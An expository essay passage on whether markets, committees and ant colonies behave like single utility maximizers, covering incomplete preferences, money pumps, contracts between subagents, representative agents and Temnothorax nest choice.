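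The pizza committee never pays, because it turns down every swap that would make either member worse off. Gustafsson would reply that such a rule can't make it irrational to choose differently later on. He assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what the chooser had before. His argument is therefore about what rationality requires, and it doesn't provide a way to take money from a group whose members actually have vetoes and use them.

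### How many members does a committee need?

Wentworth claims that a unanimous committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. To see why, suppose an arrow runs from each option to every option the chooser would swap it for. Wentworth counts A as preferred to C if a path of arrows leads from C to A, which assumes that someone who would swap C for B and B for A would also swap C directly for A. If the arrows never form a loop, one can line up the options so that every arrow points forwards, and use each option's position in the line as its utility.

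For the original four pizzas, one such line is cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. It agrees with all the committee's preferences but adds a preference for mushroom over pepperoni. Swapping pepperoni and mushroom gives another line, which adds the opposite preference. If each line is one member's ranking and every change needs both members' consent, neither extra preference takes effect and only the original ones remain.

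The same method works in general. Suppose the chooser can't rank options X and Y. Adding an arrow from X to Y can't create a loop, because a loop would need a path from Y back to X, and then the chooser would already prefer X to Y. So some line puts Y after X, and by the same reasoning another puts X after Y. A committee with a member for every possible line agrees on all the chooser's preferences and on nothing else.

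A much smaller committee is usually enough. Mathematicians call the minimum number of members the order dimension of the preferences. For the pizza committee, this number is two, even with extra mushrooms on the menu.

Other preferences need more members. Suppose a menu has one pizza for each of three toppings (pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy) and one for each pair of them. The chooser prefers each two-topping pizza to a pizza with just one of its toppings, and has no other preferences. Since the chooser can't rank pepperoni alone against mushroom with anchovy, at least one member must favour pepperoni alone. Likewise, at least one member must favour mushroom alone over pepperoni with anchovy.

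These can't be the same person, because her ranking would be circular. She would rank pepperoni alone above mushroom with anchovy, which she must rank above mushroom alone. She would also rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with anchovy, which she must rank above pepperoni alone. Anchovy needs its own supporter for the same reason, which makes three members. A similar menu with a hundred toppings needs a hundred members, and with infinitely many options an infinite committee may be necessary.

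McCarthy and colleagues describe a more general version of this idea, which they trace back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. A set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions represents a chooser's preferences if

$$x \succeq y \iff u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U},$$

where $x \succeq y$ means that the chooser likes $x$ at least as much as $y$.

A system can have the preferences of such a committee without containing its members. One person who can't decide between pepperoni and mushroom has the same preferences as Wentworth's committee, and so does a group of a hundred people split into two camps. We therefore can't infer the number of agents inside a system from its order dimension. Wentworth suggests that humans behave roughly like a committee of utility maximizers, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a brain contains utility maximizers.

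### Wealth as a market's hidden state

Wentworth also uses committees to explain path dependence, where a system's choices depend on how it reached its present state. He imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent if New York is one state, but not if "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" are different states that look the same from outside.

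In a market, the hidden part of the state is the distribution of wealth. Traders have vetoes, like the members of the pizza committee, because nobody has to accept a deal that makes them worse off. A market will therefore never move wealth from one trader to another, since the loser would refuse. It has no preference between the distributions before and after such a transfer, but it may respond differently to the same outside offer depending on which distribution it has.

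Suppose three traders care only about their own peppers and mushrooms. If $p$ and $m$ are the quantities a trader holds, their utilities are

$$U_A = p^2m, \qquad U_B = pm^2, \qquad U_C = pm.$$

Compared with C, A cares more about peppers and B cares more about mushrooms. They trade in two separate markets:

| Market | Trader | Peppers | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 24,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | B | 12,000 | 8,000 |
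| 2 | C | 36,000 | 12,000 |

Each market has 36,000 peppers and 12,000 mushrooms in total, and the price in each is 3 peppers per mushroom. The number of peppers a trader would give up for one more mushroom is $p/2m$ for A, $2p/m$ for B and $p/m$ for C. This comes to 3 in every case, so nobody wants to trade any further at that price. An outsider who saw only the totals and the price could not tell the markets apart.

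The outsider now offers 55,000 peppers for 7,000 mushrooms. In market 2, C accepts because the trade raises its utility from 432 million (36,000 × 12,000) to 455 million (91,000 × 5,000). C would have accepted anything over 50,400 peppers.

In market 1, A and B can divide the gains and losses between them however they like. The cheapest way to give up 7,000 mushrooms is for A to keep 1,000 and B to keep 4,000. Each then needs 48,000 peppers to be as well off as before:

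$$48{,}000^2 \times 1{,}000 = 24{,}000^2 \times 4{,}000$$

$$48{,}000 \times 4{,}000^2 = 12{,}000 \times 8{,}000^2$$

Together they need 96,000 peppers, which is 60,000 more than they have. No other division would require fewer peppers, because at this one both would give up 24 peppers for one more mushroom. The offer of 55,000 would leave at least one of them worse off, so market 1 refuses.

No utility function of the totals can describe both responses. To explain why market 2 accepts, it would have to rate 91,000 peppers and 5,000 mushrooms above 36,000 peppers and 12,000 mushrooms, but then it couldn't explain why market 1 refuses.

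A market with the same traders and the same tastes can behave differently depending only on how wealth is distributed. For example, all three traders could be in one market, where C owns nothing in one state and A and B own nothing in the other. A large bet on the harvest could have decided which state the market is in. The AI researcher Nate Soares published a similar example in a dialogue based on a conversation with Wentworth, but the dialogue swaps the two traders' pepper-to-mushroom ratios. With the correct ratios, both traders refuse his offer.

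### When can an outsider exploit a market?

Markets 1 and 2 are both safe from money pumps. Suppose an outsider made a series of deals with the traders that left none of them worse off but left them with fewer goods in total. Returning the missing goods would make at least one trader better off than at the start and nobody worse off. The traders could have reached that improvement by trading among themselves, but at 3 peppers per mushroom they had no such trades left to make, so the outsider's deals are impossible.

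Traders who could still gain by trading with each other, however, can be exploited as a group. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) studies small bets, which we can picture as tickets that pay \$1 if it rains. Suppose Ann will buy a ticket for up to 60 cents or sell one for at least 70, while Bob will buy for up to 40 cents or sell for at least 50. Neither is exploitable alone. But an outsider can buy a ticket from Bob for 50 cents and sell it to Ann for 60, making 10 cents whether or not it rains. Ann and Bob together are then certain to lose 10 cents, although each got an acceptable price. They could have kept the 10 cents by trading with each other first.

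Nau and McCardle prove that outsiders cannot make a sure profit from a market if and only if at least one set of probabilities is compatible with everyone's prices. Ann's prices are compatible with a chance of rain between 60% and 70%, and Bob's with one between 40% and 50%. No probability fits both, so an outsider can make a sure profit. If Bob's selling price were 65 cents, any chance between 60% and 65% would fit both, and together they would look like one trader who buys at 60 cents and sells at 65.

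This imaginary trader has narrower margins than Ann or Bob but may still have incomplete preferences, since it would neither buy nor sell at 62 cents. Its probabilities aren't necessarily anyone's beliefs about the weather, because they also reflect how much each person would value an extra dollar on a rainy day.

The result depends on bets being small enough that making one doesn't change which others a trader would accept. The pepper markets also behave alike when the trade is small, since both will sell one mushroom for slightly more than 3 peppers, but the distribution of wealth matters once the outsider asks for 7,000 mushrooms.

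### Weak and strong efficiency

A system is weakly efficient if nobody can run a money pump on it. It is strongly efficient if it also never passes up a sure gain. The pizza committee is weakly efficient, but it isn't strongly efficient if it considers each offer separately. It will refuse to swap mushroom for pepperoni, or pepperoni for extra mushrooms, even though the two swaps together would take it from mushroom to extra mushrooms, which it prefers.

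A utility maximizer would accept at least one of these swaps. If it refuses to trade mushroom for pepperoni, it must like mushroom at least as much as pepperoni. It then likes extra mushrooms more than pepperoni, so it accepts the trade from pepperoni to extra mushrooms.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) similarly distinguishes choosers that nobody can force into a sure loss from choosers that neither accept sure losses nor miss sure gains. Petersen proves that incomplete preferences can meet the stricter standard if the chooser compares whole plans and never picks one worse than another available plan. A pizza committee that knew both swaps were coming would accept both. Petersen extends the result to choosers who are uncertain what will happen. So whether a group misses sure gains depends partly on how it makes decisions, not just on what its members want. A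 group that votes on each proposal as it arrives is more likely to miss them.

Wentworth thought weak efficiency was the property to expect in practice. Competition and evolution tend to eliminate systems that others can drain of resources, but they usually don't select directly against path dependence. Incomplete preferences may still not survive, because a system that keeps missing sure gains may lose out to rivals that take them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell accept a related objection from Soares, that the members of such a system could do better by signing contracts that complete its preferences.

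### What inexploitability shows about agency

The pepper example shows that a market can fail to maximize any utility function of its total holdings and still be impossible for outsiders to exploit. No such function describes how the market trades, even though every trader in it is a perfect utility maximizer.

If being inexploitable were enough to make something an agent, both pepper markets would qualify, but so would a rock. A rock never accepts a trade, so nobody can take anything from it by trading. A committee of two members with exactly opposite rankings even represents its "preferences" perfectly. A definition based on inexploitability would also have to require that the system accept some trades, and probably that it act to bring about what it prefers.

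Requiring an agent to have a utility function and some preferences excludes the rock, but it also excludes the pizza committee and any person who can't rank two careers and still couldn't if one paid slightly more. Most people would call her an agent. A market's lack of a utility function is therefore weak evidence that it isn't an agent, unless one is also willing to deny that she is.

The example also doesn't show that every market lacks a utility function. If all the traders had C's tastes, for instance, the distribution of wealth wouldn't affect which outside offers they accepted. The example doesn't rule out a utility function that depends on who owns what, either. But the traders' vetoes alone don't determine such a function, because they leave different distributions of wealth unranked.

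Wentworth's committee theorem is also limited to choices with known results. He conjectured that an inexploitable system facing uncertainty can be represented by a committee of expected-utility maximizers who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, but he hadn't proved this and called it "a wide-open problem".

McCarthy and colleagues supply part of what a proof would need. They consider incomplete preferences over lotteries with known probabilities and assume two conditions. The first, independence, says that someone prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when she prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and that the same holds for other odds. The second, continuity, says that if every mixture of X and Y is better than Z, however small the share of X, then Y alone is at least as good as Z. With finitely many possible outcomes, preferences that meet both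 conditions can always be represented by a set of expected-utility functions, though the set may be infinite. This can fail in some settings with infinitely many outcomes.

Wentworth wanted to start from the fact that nobody can exploit the system, whereas this theorem assumes independence. It also takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't apply if Ann and Bob disagree about the chance of rain.

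## Would capable traders turn a market into a single maximizer?

A group whose members have vetoes can miss gains that all of them would welcome. Soares argued that capable traders would find ways to collect those gains, and that a market that missed none would behave like a single maximizer. His argument changed Wentworth's mind about markets of highly intelligent traders, but not about all markets.

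### Side payments

Wentworth's examples treated a market as having preferences over its total stock of peppers and mushrooms. Soares replied that nobody should expect a market to have such preferences, because traders care who gets the goods. A market can reasonably accept a deal that takes 10,000 mushrooms from Alice and refuse an otherwise identical deal that takes them from Bob. These choices look inconsistent only if everyone's holdings are added together.

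Wentworth answered that a market with preferences over who gets what still passes up sure gains. Suppose an outsider offers to take a pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and also offers to give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the offer that costs her a pepper, and Bob vetoes the one that costs him mushrooms. Soares thought that economists' traders might behave like this but that smart ones would accept both offers and share the proceeds:

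| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | −1 pepper | +2 mushrooms |
| Second offer | +3 peppers | −2 mushrooms |
| Alice's gift to Bob | −1 pepper | +1 pepper |
| Total | +1 pepper | +1 pepper |

Alice's gift is a side payment, since it isn't a trade at the market price. Soares expected traders to fight for the freedom to make such payments, but thought they could often manage without them. Suppose Alice and Bob know that one of two equally likely offers is coming. One gives Alice \$1,000,000 and costs Bob \$1, and the other does the reverse. Even if they can't pay each other, they can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer arrives, and each then expects to gain about half a million dollars.

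None of this determines what the market as a whole would maximize. Adding up the traders' utilities doesn't settle it, because multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten leaves her choices the same but makes the total depend mostly on her. Soares agreed that the traders' utility functions aren't enough and that one also needs other information, such as what each trader considers fair. The market's goal would then come partly from its traders' ideas of fairness. One possible standard of fairness gives each person a utility halfway between those of her best and worst deals, which works however her utilities are scaled.

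### A contract between two pizza eaters

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell generalize Soares's argument, using themselves as the example. John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a swap. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the toppings in between:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
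| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose David and John start with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 1/2. They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they hold mushroom and pepperoni if they hold anchovy. With both vetoes in force, they keep what they have, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. But if they sign a contract in advance that waives both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

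The same contract fails if they start with mushroom only a quarter of the time. David would then give up anchovy three times as often as he gained it, and his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. John always waives his veto, and David waives his with probability $q$. They gain anchovy with probability 1/4 and give it up with probability $\tfrac{3}{4}q$, and the two probabilities are equal when $q = 1/3$.

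| Contract when the odds are 1/4 and 3/4 | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both always waive | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| David waives with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

With $q = 1/3$, they get anchovy exactly as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. Both prefer this, so both have a reason to sign.

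### From contracts to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if a group prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either. John and David's preferences are strongly incomplete because they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and can't rank anchovy against either.

The contract works the same way for any three options A, B and C where the group prefers B to A and can't rank C against either. With probability $p$ the group starts accepting swaps from A to C, and with probability $q$ it starts accepting swaps from C to B. Raising $p$ makes C more common, and raising $q$ makes it less common. If setting both probabilities to 1 makes C rarer than before, the group keeps $p$ at 1 and lowers $q$. At $q = 0$, C would be more common than before, so some value of $q$ between 0 and 1 leaves its frequency unchanged. If setting both to 1 makes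 C more common, the group lowers $p$ instead. Either way, the only change is that the group ends up with B in some cases where it would have had A.

A group with no such trio already has a utility function. Suppose it can't rank X against Y or Y against Z. Then it can't have a preference between X and Z either, because the three options would form such a trio. The options therefore fall into sets whose members the group never ranks against each other. If the group prefers one option in a set to one in another set, it must prefer everything in the first set to everything in the second. Numbering the sets from worst to best gives the utility function.

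This also describes John and David after they sign. If the random draw makes David waive his veto, their joint ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If it doesn't, they still can't rank pepperoni against anchovy, but they prefer both to mushroom, so one can treat pepperoni and anchovy as tied. They become a maximizer in both cases, though their ranking depends on the draw.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the members gain by signing contracts until no such preferences are left. They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a fully general proof. They note that their traders look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they accept or refuse a swap. They add that the utilities may be the wrong numbers to use. For example, if many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is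 worth having even to someone who hates mushrooms, and its value falls as the time for trading runs out. They suggest that a contract for such situations would have to specify a whole policy.

### Planning without a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that a chooser can avoid missing gains without completing its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems that AI safety researchers cite to show that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility risks needless losses, and argues that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, isn't about losses. It shows that a chooser can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, one of which is completeness. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than an alternative, but it assumes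 complete preferences.

Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap. Thornley answers them with a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you turned down earlier. Under this policy, Gustafsson's chooser could still swap her apple for the orange, but she wouldn't accept the slightly worse apple afterwards. She never has to act against a preference, because she can't rank the orange against the worse apple.

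Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell's traders follow an unnecessarily short-sighted rule, under which they refuse any swap that some member dislikes. John and David could compare whole plans instead. When the odds are even, accepting every offer is a better plan for both of them than refusing every offer, so they would rule out refusing everything. Wentworth replied that real traders seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they only need to assign probabilities to the possible offers. Petersen's theorem about planning with incomplete preferences does cover such uncertainty.

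A group that plans like this can make the same choice as a maximizer. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if a group can randomize between plans, a plan is Pareto optimal (no other plan is better for everyone) exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. For John and David with even odds, accepting whatever comes maximizes the weighted sum if David's share of the weight is anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. An observer who saw only this choice couldn't tell whether the pair was a maximizer with one of those weights or a planning group with incomplete preferences.

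The difference appears over several choices, since a maximizer must keep using the same weights. Suppose that on Monday a deal would raise David's utility by 1 and lower John's by 1.5, and that an unexpected deal on Tuesday would do the reverse. A group that can't rank Monday's deal against doing nothing might accept it arbitrarily. If it also accepted Tuesday's deal, both members would be 0.5 worse off than if it had refused both. Thornley's policy forbids taking both, so the group refuses Tuesday's deal, although it could have accepted or refused it if Monday's deal had never come up.

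If such constraints accumulate, a group could end up behaving like a maximizer without signing a contract. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that the constraints have limits. If a chooser discovers that it has more decisions ahead than it thought, its choices stay as arbitrary as before unless new outcomes also become available. In that case, some of its choices become constrained, but never all of them.

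Wentworth was not satisfied. He argues that the chooser picks a plan at the outset and then acts as though its preferences were complete, so the trammelling happens all at once. Petersen compares the chooser to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its original choice was still arbitrary. Both descriptions seem correct. The options a group could have chosen matter for knowing what it prefers, but Wentworth's description is more useful for predicting what a group will do once it has made its plan.

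Petersen's limit on trammelling under new outcomes also doesn't carry over easily to markets, because it assumes that anyone who can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. John and David can compare mushroom with cheese and cheese with anchovy, because both like cheese least, but they can't compare mushroom with anchovy. Any market in which some outcome would be bad for everybody has the same feature.

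An AI system could be built to meet the condition. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training systems to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Thornley argues that such a system need not complete its preferences in advance to avoid money pumps, as long as it can make a plan and stick to it. He adds that its preferences would be complete in practice, because any real action leaves some chance of every running time and the system can compare gambles of that kind. Whether incompleteness shows up in a system's behaviour therefore depends on the choices it faces.

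### Why the traders might not agree

John and David have many contracts to choose from, and disagreement over which one to sign can stop them from signing any. When they start with mushroom a quarter of the time, and John always waives his veto, David's average utility is $3 - 0.75q$ and John's is $1 + 1.5q$. Both are better off than with no contract if $q$ is between 1/6 and 2/3, but John wants it close to 2/3 and David wants it close to 1/6. If each holds out for his favourite, they sign nothing, keep their vetoes, and stay with mushroom whenever they start with it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a breakdown in bargaining would leave a group with incomplete preferences.

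More intelligent traders may still miss deals that would benefit both sides, because each has a reason to hide how much a deal is worth to him. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other, when it is uncertain which of them values it more. They proved in 1983 that if both are free to walk away and nobody subsidizes them, no set of rules can guarantee that they trade whenever both would benefit. The theorem already assumes that the two pursue their own interests perfectly, so making them cleverer doesn't help unless it also lets them prove what the object is worth to them.

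Removing an inconsistency may not be worthwhile, even when a group could do it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, although they face ruthless competition. Presumably either the cycles do little harm or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Bales also argues that consistency protects an agent less than it might seem to, because people mostly take advantage of others through fraud, force or superior knowledge, and a perfectly consistent agent is vulnerable to all three. An investor might do better to learn about the stock market than to make her preferences consistent.

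Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness itself. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for it succeeds when the aim is to model how advanced AI would behave, but he doesn't defend this in detail. He questions whether a system would accept the tradeoffs needed to be impossible to exploit.

Wentworth's remaining doubt is about markets whose members are too simple to write contracts. He suggested that the pancreas and the thalamus exchange energy in something like a market, but they can't be persuaded to start making side payments. Soares agreed that many existing optimizers are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, and said that his claim was about smart traders who value resources. Wentworth accepted the claim for such traders, but still wasn't sure that a market of weak agents would turn into a maximizer as it became more intelligent, because the market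 could improve without its members getting better at bargaining.

### When economists can treat a market as one agent

Economists had studied a version of this question long before, because many of their models replace a whole economy with a representative agent, a single imagined maximizer whose choices match those of the market. In 1953 Terence Gorman found the condition under which total demand doesn't depend on how income is distributed. If person $i$ has income $m_i$ and faces prices $p$, her demand for each good must have the form

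$$x_i = \alpha_i(p) + \beta(p)\,m_i$$

The first term can vary from person to person, but $\beta(p)$, the amount of the good a person buys with an extra dollar, must be the same for everyone, rich or poor. Moving a dollar from one person to another then leaves total demand unchanged.

This condition is very hard to meet. Poor households usually spend more of an extra dollar on food than rich ones do. The condition also fails for traders A and B in the pepper market, because A spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and B spends one-third. Moving a dollar from A to B reduces spending on peppers by about 33 cents.

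Takashi Negishi took a different approach in 1960. He showed that, under standard assumptions, the outcome of a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. A trader's weight is one divided by the utility that an extra dollar would bring her, so rich traders usually have larger weights. If markets are complete, people can trade in advance for delivery of any good in any circumstance, such as peppers to be delivered only if the harvest fails. As long as they also agree about the probabilities, the same weights then apply whatever happens. The whole market acts like one maximizer with the utility function

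$$W(X) = \max \sum_i \lambda_i U_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = X$$

where $X$ is the total stock of goods, $x_i$ is what trader $i$ receives, and $\lambda_i$ is her weight. Wentworth and Lorell refer to this connection in an alternative title for their essay, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

We can use Negishi's weights to work out how a contract would affect A and B, whose market refused 55,000 peppers for 7,000 mushrooms although C accepted. We first take the logarithm of each trader's utility, which makes her averse to risk but doesn't change her ranking of bundles. A and B are equally wealthy, so their weights are equal. $W$ then ranks total stocks by the number of peppers times the number of mushrooms, as C does. If a contract fixed those weights, A and B would accept the offer too.

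That deal would lower B's log utility by 0.82 and raise A's by 0.98. But suppose they had expected either this offer or its mirror image, 18,333 mushrooms for 21,000 peppers, with equal probability. The mirror-image offer would reverse their gains and losses, so each would gain on average by agreeing beforehand to accept both. This applies Soares's argument to Wentworth's kind of example. It works only if they sign before they know which offer is coming, because B would refuse this one afterwards.

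Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent why they aren't rich yet. If traders are missing gains, someone could charge a fee for arranging the contracts that collect them. This challenge has some force against economists who think that markets lack useful kinds of insurance. It has less against those who only mean that Gorman's condition fails, because an economy with complete markets can violate that condition and still leave no gains to collect. Such an economy has a representative agent in Negishi's sense, but redistributing wealth would change the weights on each trader's utility and therefore the agent's preferences.

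In 1992 the economist Alan Kirman criticized the use of representative agents more broadly. He used results by Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu to argue that there is no good reason to expect a crowd of maximizers to act like one maximizer. Even a representative agent that matches the market's current choices may respond differently from the market when a government changes its policy. It may also prefer one situation to another when everyone it represents prefers the opposite. So even if a market behaves like a single maximizer, its apparent utility function may be a poor guide to what is good for anyone in it.

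### Traders who disagree about the facts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the traders agree about which offers are likely. Traders who disagree may not find a contract they both like, but they can bet on what will happen. Critch's main theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal plan must look like when two people who know each other's beliefs and still disagree build a machine to act for both of them.

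The machine must judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It must also shift weight towards whoever better predicted what it observes. If the starting weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the two people gave an observation $o$ the probabilities $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$, the first person's new share of the weight is

$$\frac{w_1 P_1(o)}{w_1 P_1(o) + w_2 P_2(o)}$$

Suppose they start with equal weights, and one puts the chance of rain at 80% while the other puts it at 20%. If it rains, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and if it stays dry, they become 0.2 and 0.8. This is the same formula used to update probabilities on evidence, but here it changes how much each one's wishes count.

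Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27, which is more than the 20 from a guaranteed half. No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both of them. If Alice's share of the weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the person with more weight.

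When the two people have the same beliefs, their predictions are equally good and the weights never change. Critch's theorem then reduces to the economist John Harsanyi's recommendation to maximize a fixed weighted sum of utilities.

Betting markets can shift influence in the same way without a machine or a joint plan. Suppose two people have \$50 each and can buy tickets for 50 cents that pay \$1 if it rains, or tickets at the same price that pay \$1 if it stays dry. Each spends all her money, split between the two tickets according to her forecast. One thinks rain is 80% likely, so she spends \$40 on rain tickets and \$10 on dry ones. The other thinks it is 20% likely and does the reverse. If it rains, the first has \$80 and the second has \$20. The market's later purchases will then reflect the first person's tastes more than before, and an observer might think the market's goals had changed.

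So even perfect contracts don't remove path dependence when traders disagree, because what the group does next still depends on who has been right so far. The group is still carrying out a single plan that everyone accepted at the start, and we can describe it as a maximizer. But Critch shows that this maximizer acts as if one hidden fact settled both how the world works and whose utility function is the correct one to pursue.

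Someone also has to enforce the plan. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of this work, notes that such contracts implicitly settle bets and work only if the parties are still willing to uphold them afterwards. After a rainy day, the person whose weight has fallen to 0.2 would like to renegotiate. Critch adds that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, because a machine that serves one person and ignores the other also meets it. People may exaggerate how well they could do without a deal, or misreport their beliefs. Someone who knows the other person has private information should also learn from it before betting against her.

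### Coalitions that don't merge

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2025 that agents are coalitions of cooperating subagents. On this view, a group doesn't need to merge into a single maximizer to count as an agent. An earlier related essay, *Coalitional agency*, starts from the argument that as AI systems become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic until each system maximizes one simple thing. One reason this might not happen is that agents tend to protect the goals they already have.

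Ngo wants the theory to be scale-free, so that the same description applies to a whole and to its parts. *Hierarchical Agency* explains that this rules out a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because it would have agents at one level and something else at the next. By that standard, Wentworth and Lorell's contract wouldn't be enough; they would also have to show that John and David together are the same kind of thing as John.

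A coalition of this kind needn't maximize expected utility. Suppose Alice and Bob have a cake that they can't cut, and they regard giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob as equally good. A coalition that cares about fairness may strictly prefer to toss a coin. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference, because it values a coin toss between two equally good outcomes exactly as much as either outcome. The coalition also has to honour the toss, even though it faces the same choice as before once the coin comes up for Alice, and would prefer to toss again.

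One critic objected that such coalitions are unstable because their members could pick a leader at random and become a maximizer. Ngo replied that this would be a very bad deal for them. In Critch's example, where the robot can cut the cake, Alice and Bob would each get a utility of 20 by sharing it, but would each expect only 15 if a coin toss decided who was in charge and the winner took the whole cake. Ngo granted that coalitions can collapse, much as countries can fall into dictatorship, but he thought countries that do so tend to lose out to those that don't.

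This answers the suggestion of a random leader, but a maximizer that gives Alice and Bob equal weight would also cut the cake in half. To show that coalitions are a distinct kind of agent, Ngo would need cases in which capable members have lasting reasons to reject fixed weights. Two candidates are disagreement about the facts and the difficulty of getting members to report their wishes honestly. Critics have said the proposal needs much more mathematics to become a theory of agency, and it doesn't yet provide a test that one could apply to the tin market.

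## Does an ant colony make choices of its own?

Biologists can give the same problem to a whole ant colony and to one of its workers alone, and see which chooses more consistently. This comparison is hard to arrange for a market. They have mostly done this with *Temnothorax*, a genus of tiny ants that live in rock crevices and hollow acorns, and the problem is usually choosing a new nest.

### How a colony moves house

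These ants move when their acorn breaks or decays or, in the laboratory, when an experimenter takes the roof off the nest. Scouts, which make up about a quarter of the workers (Tyler, Vassie and Sasaki, 2024, *Does the history of option quality affect nest site choice*), then look for a new nest. A scout that finds a cavity goes inside and judges it by features such as darkness and entrance width. The ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances.

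If the scout rejects the cavity, she keeps searching. If she accepts it, she goes home and leads one nestmate back to it in what biologists call a tandem run. The follower inspects the cavity herself and, if she accepts it too, fetches another ant. More scouts accept a good nest than a poor one, so the good nest gains supporters faster.

Once enough ants, called a quorum, have gathered in one nest, they stop leading tandem runs and start carrying the queen, the brood and the remaining workers there. *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* reports that ants sense a quorum through direct contact with one another. No ant has to count the others. The paper also reports that the number required depends on what an ant has been doing. She needs to find more nestmates in the nest to start carrying immediately than to switch to carrying after a few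 tandem runs.

Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, modelled the scouts as ants with fixed standards and no memory of other nests. Each ant has a threshold $a$, drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. When she visits a nest of quality $b$, she misjudges it by a random error $\varepsilon$, which also has a standard deviation of 1. She accepts the nest if

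$$b + \varepsilon > a$$

and otherwise goes on searching. The model gives the good nest a quality of 6 and the poor nest a quality of 4, so on average an ant accepts the good nest 76% of the time and the poor one 24% of the time.

A colony of such fallible scouts could still choose reliably. Suppose every scout has exactly these chances, comes across both nests equally often, and searches until she accepts one. She will accept the good nest 76% of the time. If the scouts decide independently and the first nest to gain ten supporters wins, the colony picks the good nest more than 99% of the time. Real colonies make more mistakes than this, partly because scouts find one nest faster than the other and recruitment magnifies an early lead.

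### Does any ant compare the nests?

An ant that rejects a poor nest, forgets it and then accepts a good one looks just like an ant that has compared the two. Biologists used to think that some ants did compare nests. In an early experiment with three colonies, 79% of the active ants visited both a good nest and a poor one, and 92% of the ants that switched between nests recruited to the good one. When Robinson and colleagues simulated the experiment with forgetful ants, the figures were 85% and 98%.

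To tell the two apart, Robinson and colleagues attached radio tags to 752 ants in six colonies and gave each colony one good nest and two poor ones, all equally far away. An ant that compares nests should go back to the good nest after seeing a poor one. Only 20 ants visited the good nest, then a poor nest, and then moved on before the colony reached a quorum. Eleven returned to the good nest and nine went to the third nest, about as expected by chance. But with so few ants, eleven or fewer would return about one time in nine even if the true return rate were 70%. The results also don't rule out a cleverer rule in which an ant raises her standard after seeing a good nest.

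A later experiment, reported in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (Robinson, Feinerman and Franks, 2014), prevented individual ants from comparing two nests. Each nest had a door that read the ants' radio tags. Once an ant had entered one nest, the door of the other stayed shut to her until the colony reached a quorum. Each of the six colonies moved once under this restriction and once with both doors open to every tagged ant.

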